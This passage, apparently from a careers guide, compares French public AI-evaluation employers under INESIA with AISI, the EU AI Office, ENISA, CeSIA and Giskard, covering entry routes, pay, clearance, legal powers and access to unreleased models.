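A master's student should begin with an internship while still enrolled, because French placements require an agreement signed by the university. For a spring placement, students should write to Inria teams and LNE the previous autumn, and to ANSSI earlier, to leave time for clearance. Pay is low, with a legal minimum of a little over €4 an hour for placements longer than two months. During the internship, students can ask about doctoral funding for the following autumn. The Bordeaux team, for example, gives priority to applications received before 30 June for a start in September or October.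 Students who don't want a doctorate can apply to PEReN or ANSSI as junior engineers, but should expect two or three years' experience to be an advantage or a requirement.

A good first step for a recent PhD in machine learning is to write to two or three Inria teams that work on auditing or attacking models, briefly describe a test they have built, and ask which posts are coming up. If a team makes an offer, it makes sense to settle any questions about restricted access, renewal and links with INESIA before signing. A 12-month contract leaves little time, so it also makes sense to prepare for Inria's research competition from the start and watch the economy ministry's portal for PEReN posts. When PEReN requires two years' experience, candidates can point out that French law counts a doctorate as professional research experience.

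Experienced security engineers with French nationality should apply to ANSSI first. Before applying, they can look up their profile on the DINUM grid and decide on the lowest salary they would accept. At the interview, they should ask how much of the job concerns AI systems, since a post in intrusion detection may involve none of INESIA's work. They should keep their current job until they have both the clearance and a signed contract. Engineers without French nationality will probably do better to start with LNE, or with Inria if they have a doctorate.

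## How does INESIA compare with other European routes?

For a French-speaking researcher who wants to test AI systems, the main public alternatives to INESIA's four member bodies are the AI Security Institute (AISI) in London, the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in Athens. Paris also has a non-profit, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), and private evaluators such as Giskard.

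### London: money and early access

The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is part of the British government's science and technology department. In mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The closest published French figure is for Inria's programme on AI evaluation, whose entire €13.5 million budget is about a fifth of what AISI receives in one year. AISI's funding also looks fairly secure, since the British government's 2025 spending plans included £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

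AISI tests leading models before developers release them, under agreements with the companies and without any legal power to demand access.

A hacking test that AISI reported in December 2026 gives an idea of its work. Staff built an imitation of a company's computer network and checked whether a model could break in without help. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), they did not plant a way in, so a model had to find one itself. Both of these OpenAI models succeeded. Staff had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do with these models. The network also had no human defenders, so the test doesn't show how the models would fare against a security team. AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

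Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve a test that had taken five months to design, build and secure. The British AI minister said nobody had expected a model to pass before 2027. Evaluators now have to replace their hardest tests faster than planned, which is difficult even for AISI and would be harder for a handful of people on loan from other work.

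AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsors visas. Vetting is the bigger obstacle for someone moving from France. AISI says the two more common levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level requires ten. Not every post needs them. The *Misuse Red Team* post, advertised with a deadline of 30 September 2026, required only basic checks, though AISI strongly preferred people eligible for one of the two more common levels.

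That advertisement put most offers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. Even the bottom of the range is more than twice what Inria appeared to offer for its NoLeFa-84 post, though London is expensive. Part of the British salary is a "technical allowance", which doesn't count towards the employer's pension contribution. For someone on £105,000, the employer contributes 28.97 per cent of a £61,620 base, or about £17,900 a year.

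Openings can change within weeks. On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute had eight listings on its job board, four of which were only calls for expressions of interest. By 23 November its careers page listed no open technical posts.

### Brussels: legal powers

Of these bodies, only the AI Office can compel developers of general-purpose models to act. According to the European Commission, it can evaluate models, request information and measures from developers, and apply sanctions. Under the AI Act, fines for these developers can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They apply to models on the EU market, so the Office has less power over a model that a developer is still testing in private.

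The Office's first known use of its powers was modest. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Technical staff in Brussels will probably spend a lot of time reading companies' responses and judging whether they are adequate. Some researchers would find that frustrating, while others may like that companies have to answer.

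The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen in a reply to a member of the European Parliament (reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. By either count, the team is less than half the size of AISI's technical staff, and it has to deal with every large developer that sells in the EU.

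The EU AI Office has had trouble recruiting. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. Virkkunen's later figure suggests that the Office missed that target or lost staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the safety and regulation units at 71 people combined, with about 40 more positions expected in 2027.

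These are temporary jobs. A call from the European Commission (2026), with a deadline of 8 September, offered one-year contracts in Brussels that could be extended to six years in total. After six years the contract ends, with no equivalent of the French route to a permanent one. EU staff rules normally require citizenship of a member state, thorough knowledge of one EU language and satisfactory knowledge of another. A French speaker with good English meets the language requirements. Basic pay for graduate-level contract staff starts at a little over €4,000 a month before allowances, and staff pay an EU tax on it instead of national income tax.

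### Athens: access after a wait

ENISA had a little over 100 staff in 2025 and a budget of a little over €25 million a year for all its cybersecurity work. It advises governments, coordinates responses to large incidents and helps prepare security certification, but it has no power to make an AI developer hand over a model.

In September 2026 ENISA was testing how well Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, finds vulnerabilities. The American company Anthropic had released the model only to approved partners, who had had access since June. The EU had to negotiate for access, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), which also reported that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) added that Anthropic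 had promised access three months earlier and that the agency still could not use a newer version, Mythos 5.1.

ENISA's staff can therefore work with models that the public cannot use, but they may get them late. ENISA acts for the whole EU and still waited three months for a model that private partners already had. INESIA, a French grouping without legal personality, can't count on getting models sooner unless the French government negotiates on its behalf.

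ENISA hires under the same EU staff rules as the Commission, usually on renewable fixed-term contracts. Its work suits security specialists more than machine-learning researchers.

### Paris: a non-profit and a start-up

CeSIA, founded in 2024, is a small organisation funded by grants and donations. It does research, teaching and advocacy, and has no legal powers. In July 2025 its researchers published a comparison of commercial tools that flag harmful requests to a chatbot. A general language model, when asked whether a request was harmful, did much better than most of the specialised products. The study required only access to the products, so a small team can do useful work without a developer's cooperation. CeSIA also helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, which asked governments to agree on limits that no AI system should cross. A civil servant could not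 easily campaign like that. CeSIA employs people under private law, and candidates may want to ask how many months of funding a post has.

Giskard sells tests of applications built on language models to companies such as AXA and Michelin. Its advertisement for an *AI Safety & Security Researcher*, which had closed by December 2025, offered a permanent contract in Paris at €60,000 to €90,000 a year gross, plus 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the company's shares. Applicants needed strong English and either a PhD in machine learning or equivalent experience, but there was no nationality condition. Giskard promised an offer within four weeks, after three interviews and a technical exercise.

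The company also does public research. In 2025 it published Phare, a set of tests in English, French and Spanish, and found that models told to answer briefly made more factual errors. Its independence is limited, because a co-founder of Mistral AI was among its first investors and Mistral was a partner in a €3 million research grant that Giskard won in 2024. Both links are relevant to Phare's results, which cover Mistral's models.

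### The options side by side

| Body | Size and money | Access to unreleased models | Legal powers | Recent work | Entry and pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INESIA | No separate budget or headcount known (Dec 2026) | Unclear | None of its own | First publication (Dec 2026) | Through a member body; Inria offered from €2,692, apparently per month (Sept 2025) |
| AISI | £66m a year, 100+ technical staff (mid-2026) | Yes, by agreement | None over developers | Hacking test (Dec 2026) | Almost all nationalities for technical posts; £65,000–£145,000 (Sept 2026) |
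| AI Office | 140+ staff, about 40 on safety (2026); Commission budget | No general right before release | Can evaluate models, demand changes and fine | First information requests (Aug 2026) | EU citizens; one year, up to six (Sept 2026); from just over €4,000 a month |
| ENISA | Just over 100 staff, over €25m a year (2025) | Restricted models, sometimes late | None over AI developers | Tests of Mythos 5 (Sept 2026) | EU citizens; EU contracts and pay scales |
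| CeSIA | Small team; grants and donations | No official channel | None | Study of misuse detectors (July 2025) | Private-law contract; pay varies by post |
| Giskard | Start-up; €1.5m first round (2022) | Mostly tests clients' applications | None | Phare (2025) | Permanent contract, English; €60,000–€90,000 (2025) |

INESIA pays less than AISI, and its access to models is less proven. An applicant who cares mainly about pay or model access has little reason to choose INESIA over AISI.

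Permanent research posts are the best of these. An Inria research scientist who wins the yearly competition has a job for life and considerable freedom to choose topics. The AI Office's contract posts offer nothing similar, and a permanent contract at Giskard lasts only as long as the company has money. Evaluation needs people who stay, because questions such as how far a test result predicts behaviour in the real world will take years to answer. But the competition is hard, and most people who join Inria will start on short contracts.

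The claim that one person can shape methods at INESIA is also partly true, because ANSSI's approach to testing AI products is still unsettled. But a method has influence only if someone uses it. AISI can run a new test on a model that is about to be released, while a French researcher may design a good test and have no pre-release model to run it on.

The AI Office, not France, supervises the most advanced general-purpose models, which weakens the regulatory case for choosing INESIA. A researcher who would rather work on the systems left to national authorities, such as recruitment software, has a good reason to prefer PEReN or LNE to Brussels. National security is a better reason for French citizens to choose INESIA, because ANSSI is part of the SGDSN. Someone who moves to Britain would usually need to live there for two years before getting clearance for comparable work.

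Membership of the International Network doesn't distinguish INESIA much, because the United Kingdom and the European Union are members too, but it could become more valuable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a report that Virkkunen wants closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. France would need people for that and, with few specialists available, might involve junior staff early.

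### The objections

INESIA's dispersed structure is a drawback for anyone who learns best from colleagues nearby. At AISI, people who attack models work in the same organisation as people who study alignment, whereas an Inria engineer and an ANSSI engineer may work on related problems and never meet. Joint projects such as PANAME, the privacy-testing library, partly make up for this, so it matters which project a candidate joins.

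INESIA's uncertain resources are less of a threat to permanent staff than to people on short contracts, because INESIA pays no salaries. If the government closed it, a tenured Inria researcher or an LNE engineer on a permanent contract would still have a job. A postdoc on a 12-month contract has no such protection, and their next post may depend on a programme whose budget nobody has announced.

Slow hiring is harder to get around. Clearance at ANSSI can take months and Inria's competition runs once a year, whereas Giskard aimed to make an offer in four weeks. AISI isn't especially quick either: selection for its red-team post has up to six stages. The only practical remedy is to apply to several employers at once.

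The most serious objection is that none of INESIA's known projects focuses on alignment research, which tries to prevent misalignment. AISI lists alignment and control among its research areas, and in October 2026 it was advertising for an "alignment red team". A researcher at Inria could still work on alignment, possibly with British money, since AISI says it is mobilising more than £15 million in grants for research around the world. But the researcher would have to take the initiative and find a willing supervisor.

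Accounts from insiders would help settle some of these questions, but the most visible ones appear in recruitment material, where the employer chooses what to quote. AISI's careers page quotes its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who found the mix of technical, policy and civil service colleagues motivating, and its former research director, Yarin Gal, who praised the impact of the work. Before accepting an offer from any of these bodies, a candidate would learn more from talking for half an hour with someone who recently left the team.
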